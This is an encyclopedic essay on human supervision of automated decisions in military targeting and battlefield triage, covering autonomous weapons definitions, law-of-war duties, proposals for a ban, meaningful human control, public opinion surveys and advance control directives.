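# Human Supervision of Automated Decisions to Use Lethal Force or Save Lives in Military and Emergency Operations

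## How machines take part in decisions to kill and to rescue

Armed forces use software to find targets, to recommend which of them to attack and, in some weapons, to fire. Emergency services and military medics use it, or plan to use it, to find people in danger and work out whom to help first. A person usually stays in charge on paper, but governments, lawyers, soldiers and philosophers have long disputed how much that person controls in practice. Their dispute is about supervision, which is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop an automated decision.

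Much of the AI software used by militaries affects what a person sees before making a decision. Public debate has focused instead on the "killer robot", a machine that picks out a human being and kills without anyone's approval. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) treats that machine as an edge case among the military uses of AI.

### One target

Armies divide the work of targeting in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals, staff draw up target lists and choose the means of attack, a unit carries out the mission, and someone assesses the result. Within those phases, a single target, such as a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, passes through six steps: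 find, identify, assess, approve, strike and review.

Finding the truck means picking it out of drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals. These pile up faster than analysts can go through them, so software filters them and flags what looks relevant. To identify the truck, an analyst or a program then compares it with what the staff already know about enemy transport. When the target is a person, Blanchard and Bruun describe software that compares someone's daily movements with those of existing suspects and nominates the people who match.

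The staff next assess what destroying the truck would gain, who else is near it, and which munition would destroy it with the least damage to its surroundings. Software can map the surrounding infrastructure and estimate the harm to civilians. One American company has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose the munition. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. Tracking software updates the truck's position until the weapon arrives. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly tracks people in this way through their mobile phones. After the strike, software can help review the damage. In practice, the steps overlap, and units return to earlier ones.

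Software in this sequence only makes recommendations until the commander approves the strike. It acts on its own only during the strike, and only if the weapon can choose what to hit. But recommending and deciding are not fully separate, because a program that ranks targets also determines which ones the commander never looks at.

Requiring a person to approve an attack gives them a chance to catch an error, as happened during the American deployment in Somalia in 1992. The military ethicist Shannon French retells the case in *War and Technology*. Colonel Michael Campbell had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian settlement. As his unit came into range, the tank turrets swung towards it, and his subordinates begged for permission to fire. Campbell refused. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out; they had been playing in abandoned tanks. French asks how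 much harder it would have been to hold fire if a targeting system had firmly labelled the tanks as urgent. One case does not establish how often people catch such errors, and anecdotes like this leave out soldiers who fired in similar circumstances.

### One casualty

Suppose the strike on the truck leaves six people wounded, one of them a soldier bleeding heavily from the leg. The rescue sequence has four steps: detect, assess, rank, and treat or evacuate. A medic has to learn that the soldier is hurt, check breathing, pulse and bleeding, decide where the soldier comes in the order of treatment, and treat the soldier on the spot or send them to a hospital. Ranking the injured when not all of them can get help at once is called triage. An emergency call follows much the same steps, with a call-taker asking the questions by telephone and an ambulance in place of the medic.

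The setting changes what a medic can do. French explains that US forces divide battlefield medicine into three phases, which are roughly care under fire, while the enemy is still shooting; tactical field care, once the shooting no longer reaches the casualty; and tactical evacuation care, on the way to a hospital. In every phase the medic is both a soldier and a carer, and these roles can conflict, for example when an order requires the medic to leave a wounded person untreated.

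Software can be used at every step. Many new cars already automate detection by calling the emergency services themselves after a serious crash. For ranking, French discusses an algorithm that would advise medics on urgent triage decisions. It appeals partly because it might spare medics moral injury, a loss of confidence in one's own or other people's capacity to act justly. Drawing on work by Sara Gaines, French doubts that it would, because a medic who disagrees with the program's ranking, or later wonders whether they should have overridden it, can feel the same guilt. In treatment, some devices already act alone, such as implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock with nobody watching.

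### Recommending, acting and the loop

Militaries mainly use two types of system for these decisions. One, the decision-support system, recommends a target, priority or action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Some only describe (three men, one kilometre away, approaching), some predict, and some propose a course of action. French thinks these differences matter a good deal. In a scenario French takes from two other writers, a soldier's screen shows a 59 percent chance that a group of men is hostile and lists a strike as one option. French would rather the screen showed where the men are and what they are doing, and left the soldier to judge whether they are hostile.

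An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or sound, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The matching may or may not use AI. A landmine fits this description because it explodes under whatever presses on it. A weapon is not autonomous in this sense if its software only steers it or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

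The United States defines the term in nearly the same words in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without the operator's input. There is agreement on the core of the definition, but its limits are still disputed. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), published on the law and security site Just Security, found that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The American wording may also change. President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 that directs the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms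 Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

People in the field often describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a person in the loop, each action needs that person's approval. In the American Patriot air-defence missile's manual mode, for example, the system detects and selects a target, but an operator must engage it. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it, as with the rapid-fire guns that defend a warship against incoming missiles. With people off the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running, as with a landmine.

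These labels describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same Patriot has an "auto-fire" mode in which it engages the selected target independently of the operator, so changing a setting turns something close to a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. The labels also carry little legal weight. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the directive's 2023 revision, observed that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

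How a mistake leads to a death depends on the type of system. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is harmed until a person believes the output and acts on it. This step is a safeguard only if the person is able and willing to disbelieve the output. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, can make this check a formality.

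According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use today's autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they caused led to treaties against them. The ICRC also says that these limits on the use of autonomous weapons are under pressure from swarms, AI in targeting, and "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

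In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, ranging from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents did not oppose military AI in general. A survey cannot show that their judgments are correct, but this one suggests that objections to "killer robots" do not simply extend to all other military uses of software.

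### Three duties in the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places three duties on the people who plan, order or carry out an attack.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not aim at civilians, except those taking a direct part in the fighting and only for as long as they do, nor at fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight.
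- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if the harm they expect it to cause to civilians and civilian property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

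The requisitioned truck shows why these judgements are hard to reduce to a target profile. It is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but the next morning it may be a civilian object again and look exactly the same. A tank is a military objective by its nature and stays one. The timing of human judgement therefore matters a great deal. A commander using a decision-support system judges a particular truck at a particular time, though partly from information that software has assembled. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or when. The ICRC concludes that this person must judge in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It also rejects the idea that the weapon "decides" anything, since a human always decides to launch it.

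### What killing and rescuing have in common

Targeting and triage are similar enough to raise the same questions about supervision. Neither a strike nor a death while waiting for treatment can be undone. Time is short in both, since a ship's crew may have seconds to deal with an incoming missile and a torn artery can kill within minutes. Information is poor because of smoke, noise, broken communications or a patient who cannot speak. Both may also involve a choice between lives, as when a commander weighs the safety of troops against that of civilians near a target, or a medic treats one casualty while another waits.

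The resemblance has limits even here. A medic can reassess casualties every few minutes and change the order of treatment, but nobody can revise a strike after impact. Casualties also seldom try to deceive the people treating them, whereas enemies in war jam, hack and spoof, so the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

Killing and rescue differ more in intent, consent and the consequences of doing nothing. A commander who orders a strike means to destroy something and often to kill someone, whereas a medic who leaves a casualty until last wants that person to live but lacks the resources to treat everyone at once. Many people conclude that killing needs a human decision in a way that rescue does not. They may be right, but an automated ranking of casualties can do harm even when it is meant to save lives. French gives the example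 of a triage program that makes fewer errors overall than human medics but consistently underestimates the chances of people of one race or gender. French would not deploy it, because the kind of error matters as well as the number.

Hardly anyone objects to the implanted defibrillator, although it acts without human supervision when a life is at stake, because the patient consented to it and bears the risk. An unconscious casualty has consented to nothing, but medics can reasonably presume that the casualty wants to live, whereas an attacker has no similar basis for presuming a target's consent.

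The harm that doing nothing would cause matters most for the design of supervision. Attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must by law presume that the person is, so a supervisor who is unsure about a human target can usually hold fire. Pressing a stop button is therefore fairly safe. It is not safe in triage, because if a medic halts the program and does nothing else, the soldier with the leg wound bleeds to death. Stopping a weapon can also be deadly. A crew that switches off its defensive gun as a missile approaches may die, and holding fire spares no one because the missile has no one inside.

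### Three senses of "responsible"

If a strike meant for the army's truck hits a similar one full of fleeing civilians, the question of who was responsible can be causal, moral or legal. Anything that helped cause the deaths is causally responsible, which may include the commander, the operator, the engineer who set the target profile, a faulty sensor and the software. People are morally responsible if they deserve blame, which normally requires that they had some power to act otherwise and either knew something of the risk or were at fault for not finding out. A person, company or state is legally responsible if a court or other body can hold them liable under an existing rule.

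In ordinary cases, one of these can be present without the others. An engineer whose error contributed to the deaths is a cause of them, but is not to blame if no reasonable check would have caught the error. A state may owe compensation even if none of its soldiers did anything wrong. Machines can be causes, but according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. It is harder to say whether some person can always *fairly* be held responsible. Philosophers call a case in which nobody can a responsibility gap.

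### Three positions

Disagreement over how much a person must decide comes down to three positions.

- A person must decide each use of force against people, which would rule out the weapons that the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit: autonomous ones for attacking humans.
- Commanders can supervise a weapon by setting limits on it in advance, an approach that fits the US Department of Defense standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
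- Machines should act alone where that saves more lives, a view that draws support from the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument, which French disputes, that robots could keep the laws of war better than soldiers overcome by rage or fear.

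## The view that a person must decide each use of force against people

The strictest position on the human role is that no weapon should kill a person unless another person has chosen that particular attack. Its best-known defenders are the ICRC, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and several philosophers who write about human dignity. They object to weapons that, once activated, rely on sensors rather than people to determine exactly what to attack, as Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes. They want to ban any such weapon that could attack a human being.

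### The proposed ban

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, along with any autonomous weapon whose effects its user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks, and only where there are no civilians. They would also have to limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and make sure a person could step in.

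Human Rights Watch proposes something similar, including a ban on weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, had already argued for the idea in its briefing *Targeting people* (2019). But in August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that states had still not addressed anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In November, a review conference in Geneva ended without a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) regretted. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban.

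Timing matters to the campaigners because the ICRC thinks a ban works best before anyone develops the weapon. Its two preferred precedents are the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later protocol against blinding lasers, both adopted before the weapons were used in battle. The chance to act that early may be passing, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons already in use in war.

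Neither proposed ban covers decision-support systems, so a commander who approved a computer-generated list of names after a few seconds' thought would not violate either treaty. A munition that finds and attacks tanks could also remain legal under the ICRC's conditions, even though tanks have crews.

### What a machine cannot grasp

One argument for the ban starts from what anyone who kills ought to understand.

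1. It is wrong to kill a person without weighing what that person would lose.
2. Weighing the loss takes some grasp of what a life is worth to whoever is living it.
3. A machine that compares sensor readings with a target profile has no such grasp.
4. A machine therefore should not settle which person dies.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches much the same conclusion. He says we cannot accept "an automated system making the decision to take a human life" (quoted in Leonard Kahn's essay on dignity in Lucas, Syse and colleagues' *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, 2023).

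The third premise seems true of weapons that react to heat, shape or weight. It may not hold for every future machine, since philosophers disagree about whether software could ever understand what death is. A more immediate problem is that a bullet doesn't understand death either, and people don't object to that because the shooter does. An autonomous weapon also has a commander who launches it, and if that commander weighs the decision to kill, the machine's understanding hardly matters.

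Defenders can answer that the commander has not weighed the life of each person the weapon kills. The commander knows that the weapon will probably kill some enemy soldiers within the hour, but not that it will kill a particular soldier who has just dropped a rifle and is running for a ditch. This difference is real, but how much it matters depends on how individual the weighing has to be. Soldiers have never met a very high standard of individual weighing; a machine-gunner who fires into a treeline, for example, does not weigh the life of anyone in it.

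### Killing as sorting

The dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

1. Human beings have a moral standing that forbids others to treat them like things or pests.
2. A process that kills whoever matches a pattern, with no person considering them, treats them in that way.
3. Killing by such a process therefore wrongs its victims, including soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill.

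"Dignity" is a vague word, and Kahn reports that critics have called it useless and squishy. Kahn uses it to mean a high moral status that people have because of certain valuable features, above all their capacity to govern their own lives by their own values. To treat people as if they lacked those features is to humiliate them.

Kahn explains the second premise with a derelict university building full of vermin that carry a deadly disease. The university could send in either workers or an autonomous robot to kill them. Most people would see nothing wrong with using the robot, and might prefer it. Many of the same people would balk at sending a robot to clear a building of enemy soldiers, even if it picked its targets as accurately as a human and the deaths were no more painful. On this view, the second case is worse because the act expresses contempt. Kahn quotes two other writers who compare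 the victim to an animal on an automated conveyor belt.

Political and religious leaders have taken up the idea too. In October 2023 the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), Owuamanam, a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, takes Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI literally for weapons. Owuamanam adds that automated force will do the most harm to people who can neither build such weapons nor resist them. If so, some populations would be sorting others, which makes the charge of contempt more concrete.

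The argument is weakest in its claim that using an autonomous weapon expresses contempt for the people it targets. A commander might choose such a weapon out of concern for civilians and feel no contempt for anybody. Defenders then have to say that the act is insulting whatever the commander intends, as a gesture can be insulting by convention. That is plausible, but then whether the act is wrong in this way depends partly on how people understand it, and such understandings change.

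### Legal judgment at the wrong moment

The legal argument needs no theory of dignity or of machine minds.

1. The duty of distinction protects civilians who take no part in the fighting, and fighters who have given up or are too badly hurt to go on.
2. Whether someone belongs to one of these groups depends on conduct, intention and setting, and can change within seconds.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge lawfulness at activation, and a general target profile cannot make the judgment later.
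4. The user therefore cannot be confident that autonomous attacks on people will be lawful.

The ICRC supports the second premise with examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. The two thefts look the same to a sensor. Surrender has no single agreed signal. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, but Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a weapon before raising both hands may move much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or stagger towards the enemy's lines for help.

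Using many weapons at once makes this problem worse. International law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that released a swarm unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could expect many strikes on people who were already out of the fight. The ICRC thinks this might amount to denying quarter, depending on how the army used the swarm.

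This is the strongest of the three arguments, though its conclusion is a matter of degree. The ICRC says only that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. That judgment depends on sensors, software and battlefields, so it could turn out wrong for a sealed-off area containing only armed troops, or for a future machine that recognizes surrender better than a frightened young soldier does. Existing law also partly addresses this risk. By the ICRC's reading, attackers may have to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike if doing so is feasible and would spare civilians.

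Of the three arguments, only the legal one explains where the ICRC draws its line. The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks against warships but not against people, because a warship, like a tank, stays a military objective, while a person's status can change at any moment. This explanation is not complete, since crews can surrender too. Dignity alone, however, would support a wider ban than the ICRC proposes. If it is degrading for a sensor to select an infantryman, it is hard to see why it is less degrading to select a warship with two hundred sailors aboard. The ICRC's position paper leaves ethics out of its scope, although in an ICRC statement its former president Peter Maurer based the same ban on both ethics and law.

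### What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", the standard that people must really control each use of force, not just formally approve it. The phrase has been central to the debate for more than a decade, and its critics say nobody knows what it requires. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) points out that some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count the work of an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. Holland Michel also finds the phrase too passive, because an army can have a kill switch and a chain of command that nobody is obliged to use.

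Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful operator is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases and tiredness. Software could make operators think before they act, for instance by requiring them to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near a target before they can approve an attack. Mindfulness is a sensible thing to want from an operator, but it would be a difficult treaty standard because Holland Michel calls it measurable without offering a measure, and an inspector can check for a stop button more easily than for a state of mind. It may work better in investigations after an attack, as Holland Michel also suggests, when investigators can ask whether the operator paid attention, trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly.

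Campaigners have a fair reply to the charge of vagueness. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 told diplomats that the phrase is shorthand and that more specific obligations have to give it substance. The law of war already uses words like "excessive" and "feasible", whose meaning lawyers and soldiers have had to work out, but it is an open question whether anyone can do the same for this phrase.

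The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system, meaning the people and the machine together, to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understood what it could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

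Suppose a commander expects an enemy platoon to cross a valley at dusk and activates a loitering munition there for an hour. The munition attacks any warm, moving shape the size of an adult. After forty minutes it dives on a soldier and kills him.

The test for tracking is whether the munition would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. The commander attacked because the platoon was on its way to fight, and that reason would no longer have applied if the soldier had surrendered. But he would still have been warm, moving and the size of an adult, so the munition would have killed him anyway, as it would have killed a farmer. The strike fails the tracking condition even if the soldier was a lawful target, because none of the facts that made him one affected what the munition did.

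Tracing depends on what people knew. Perhaps the commander believed, after a short briefing, that the munition could recognise raised hands. The engineers knew that it could not, but did not know that anyone would use it in a valley with farms. Then nobody understood both the machine and the situation, and the strike also fails the tracing condition. Better training could fix this. A commander who knew exactly what the munition reacts to, and who accepted having to answer for the result, would satisfy tracing, even though the munition would still kill the man with his hands up.

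An operator could instead have a live video feed and a button to approve each dive. If the operator sees the raised hands and refuses, the system as a whole has responded to the right reason. If the operator approves every request without looking, it has not, so the two conditions require more than a person in the loop. They also don't always require a person to decide. If a future munition could reliably recognise surrender, injury and civilian status, and its commander understood its limits, the strike could satisfy both conditions with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give campaigners a good account of what is wrong with the valley strike, but not a reason why a person must decide every time. For that, campaigners still need either the ICRC's claim that no machine can read these situations well enough or the dignity argument.

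### Shells, mines and soldiers

Older weapons are a problem for the view that autonomous killing is uniquely degrading. An artillery crew fires at a map reference many kilometres away, and the shell kills whoever is there. Nobody in the crew has considered them as individuals. If killing people this way denies their dignity, artillery does so routinely, yet hardly anyone wants to ban it for that reason.

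The usual reply is that the crew chose a place and a time, someone judged who was likely to be there, and the shell lands soon afterwards without selecting anyone. This supports the legal argument well, because a judgment made a minute before impact is less likely to be out of date than one made an hour before. It supports the dignity argument less well, because someone whom a machine has examined and classified as a soldier has arguably received more attention than someone who happened to be under a barrage. Kahn points out the more general problem that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to agree on any feature that all of these weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity.

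Landmines are a better comparison, and they mostly support the campaigners' case. An anti-personnel mine does select its victim. A 1980 protocol restricted mines, and a 1996 revision required measures such as fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay active. An overwhelming majority of states decided that these rules were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines outright in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines have no equivalent ban, so there is a precedent for treating weapons that target people differently from weapons that target objects. The ICRC credits the 1997 treaty with a vast decrease in victims, but admits that some military powers will not give up mines before their rivals do. The precedent is also limited, which campaigners sometimes overlook, because states banned these mines for killing and maiming civilians indiscriminately. That objection would not apply in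 the same form to a weapon that could tell civilians from soldiers.

Human soldiers also kill without respect, and sometimes murder. Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position but believes that the only soldiers available will attack civilians on the way. The officer also has advanced autonomous weapons that distinguish fighters from civilians very accurately. Kahn thinks that dignity permits the officer to send the weapons, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities. Even if using them expresses contempt for the enemy's soldiers, Kahn argues, this is a lesser injury than the one civilians would suffer, because contempt alone does not take away anyone's ability to live their own life. In another version, the officer has a law-abiding company available but the weapons are even more accurate, and Kahn thinks that, other things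 being equal, the officer must use the weapons.

Defenders of the ban reply that the case assumes a machine that does not exist. Kahn agrees that today's autonomous weapons are so crude that they violate dignity by failing to tell civilians from fighters. Defenders also argue that an officer who expects troops to murder civilians has a duty to stop them, and that sending a machine instead does not fulfill that duty. They add that a human soldier can refuse, as Colonel Campbell did in front of the tanks in Somalia.

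None of this fully answers Kahn's point that dignity cannot support an *absolute* ban if such a case is even possible. The best reply is that a treaty is a rule for governments, and a good rule can forbid some acts that would have been right. If states allowed anti-personnel autonomous weapons only when they were more discriminating than soldiers, each government would judge its own weapons, in secret and in wartime. A complete ban is easier to check and harder to interpret loosely. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns how governments behave, not dignity, and it would weaken if there were a trustworthy way to test these weapons.

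### Public opinion and the Martens clause

Campaigners often say that the public agrees with them, and the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues gives this claim some support. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online until early March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about autonomous weapons and how appropriate they found the six military uses of AI, both on scales from 1 to 7 with a midpoint of 4.

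| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control (agreement) | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes (appropriate) | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention (appropriate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
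| Spain | 6.09 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.41 | 4.98 |

The first and last columns are hard to reconcile. People in every country agreed strongly that machines should *never* decide on life and death without human control. Yet the United Kingdom was the only country where the average rating for a system that does roughly that fell below the middle of the scale. The wording of the questions may explain part of this. The first question mentions no enemy, which makes its principle easy to agree with. The last question describes a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which may bring vehicles to mind, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition. Some respondents may also have thought that the commander who switched the system on was in control of it.

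Respondents who objected more strongly to lethal autonomy gave the autonomous defence system lower ratings, though their view of AI's general benefits was a much better predictor. The objection made almost no difference to ratings across all six uses combined. The average ratings may be too favourable to the technology, because people with strong objections were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not assess the uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

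Public opinion may enter the law through the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, where treaties contain no specific rule, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain a version of it. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes a meeting on whether these two principles could ever allow autonomous weapons to make life-and-death decisions. Humanitarian organisations argued against this, citing the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

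Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the narrowest reading, it restates that customary law still binds states when a treaty is silent. Others use it to interpret unclear rules in favour of protecting people. Public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by itself only on the widest reading. The International Court of Justice did not adopt that reading in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It praised the clause as a way of keeping up with military technology, but did not conclude that every use of nuclear weapons would be illegal.

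Even on the widest reading, a survey would be weak evidence of conscience, because the word suggests considered judgment rather than a quick answer to an online questionnaire. Jungherr and colleagues also polled nobody in Ukraine or any other active war zone, where people have the most at stake on both sides of the question. The results do show unease about fully autonomous killing in countries as different as Finland and China, so a government could reasonably cite them as a reason to negotiate a ban, but not as proof that one already exists in law.

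Majority opinion does not settle moral questions either, with one partial exception. If autonomous killing is wrong because it expresses contempt, then what people think it expresses is part of the evidence. The survey measured whether respondents found the weapons acceptable, not what they thought the killing expressed, and a respondent could find the weapons insulting to the dead and still want them on the border.

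## The view that commanders can supervise by setting limits in advance

Supporters of the second position think a commander can supervise an autonomous weapon by deciding beforehand where it may operate, for how long and against what, even if nobody is watching when it fires. On this view, whoever switches on the weapon can really be in control of it, as some of the people surveyed may have assumed.

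The ICRC accepts limits set in advance as part of supervising weapons aimed at military objects. The disagreement is about whether such limits can ever be enough when the target is a person, and whether someone must always be able to intervene.

### Control along the whole chain

A warship's defensive gun shows why people might try to exercise control before the moment of firing. An officer who had to approve every burst against an incoming missile would have only a few seconds and could do little more than say yes. The people who determine what the gun hits made their decisions earlier, when they had time to think. Engineers chose the speeds and headings it reacts to, testers looked for harmless objects that would also set it off, officials approved it for service, and the captain decided to switch it on in open water and not beside an airport.

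In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood (2026) describes this view with two terms from Sean Welsh. People define the weapon's rules in the "policy loop", and the weapon carries them out in the "firing loop". Wood argues that meaningful control requires people in the policy loop but does not require them in the firing loop.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises a chain of this kind that the Australian government described in 2019. It starts with legal limits on the design, followed by testing, training, the choice of weapon and its operating limits. The government must approve the deployment, and rules of engagement and targeting permissions govern each use. The armed forces must keep a record of decisions that investigators can check afterwards.

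Early decisions can prevent more mistakes than late ones. An officer who notices that the gun is tracking a passenger plane saves that plane, but a tester who finds the fault beforehand protects every plane near every ship that carries the gun. However, a fault that the testers miss reaches all of those ships. A long chain of decisions also gives each person in it a reason to assume that someone else has checked.

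### Why the human role might vary

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition. According to Tan, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment. Tan lists other factors that affect the right level, including what the weapon is for, how much time is available and how the weapon might fail.

It makes sense to want much more human judgment when a loitering munition searches a city for particular fighters than when a ship defends itself against a missile. An incoming missile resembles few harmless objects, and hesitating may kill the crew. In the city, the munition is surrounded by people who look much like its targets, but there is often time to check, and holding fire may only mean losing an opportunity. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis of the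 American position, gives a similar pair of examples: defence against drones in a high-threat area and a loitering munition in a complex urban setting.

American policy already partly reflects this reasoning. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects.

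Cases are harder when the considerations conflict. If a swarm of drones attacks a base on the edge of a city, the base commander has little time to respond, and many civilians are nearby. The commander can infer from the phrase "appropriate levels" that both facts matter, but not which should take priority. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the latest revision of the policy had missed an opportunity to clear up such ambiguity. Defenders could reply, as campaigners do about "meaningful human control", that the details have to come from more specific rules.

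But the vagueness causes practical problems. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS points out that it did not. If someone in that job could misread the policy, some units in the field will probably fail to work out the appropriate level for themselves.

### Advance control directives

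Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a way for commanders to make these judgments in writing before a mission. The model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that they would not want once they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt asks whether a commander could similarly authorise in advance what a machine does when nobody can usefully intervene. The machine might act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that they stop paying attention, or there might be too many machines to watch.

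The process starts with planning, when the commander runs the system through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They slow the simulation down for a fast system, such as a cyber defence, so that they can follow each step, and speed it up for a slow one, such as an undersea patrol, so that events come often enough to keep them alert. They use the results to work out which conditions should trigger which actions.

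Commanders also have to plan for what the system will fail to do. Devitt gives the example of an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat full of civilians during a mission. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, and a commander who has not thought about this has in effect told the vessel to sail on.

The commander then writes the directive. Devitt suggests that it should contain:

1. a general description of the system, including its weaknesses
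2. the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can operate
3. the types of mission it may carry out, and their limits
4. the law and other rules that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for which behaviour
7. safety procedures
8. what to do with a damaged machine
9. what the system must record for later review

The commander's signature records consent to what the system will do within these terms. Devitt thinks the value of that consent depends on how well informed the commander was. A care directive carries more legal weight if the patient talked with doctors at length and repeatedly than if they mentioned their wishes once. Similarly, a commander whose staff supplied only the facts that suited the staff has not really decided, and Devitt would not hold that commander morally responsible.

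During the mission, the system compares its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions set for them. It keeps a log and transmits it when contact resumes. If something goes wrong, investigators can compare the log with the directive. The manufacturer is responsible for the functions it designed, and the commander is responsible for the behaviour they authorised. Subordinates near the machine may have a duty to step in. More senior commanders must understand the directives of the units below them and accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt considers letting the planning team share responsibility, but prefers to hold particular people responsible for each act of war, because other countries must be able to judge whether it was legitimate.

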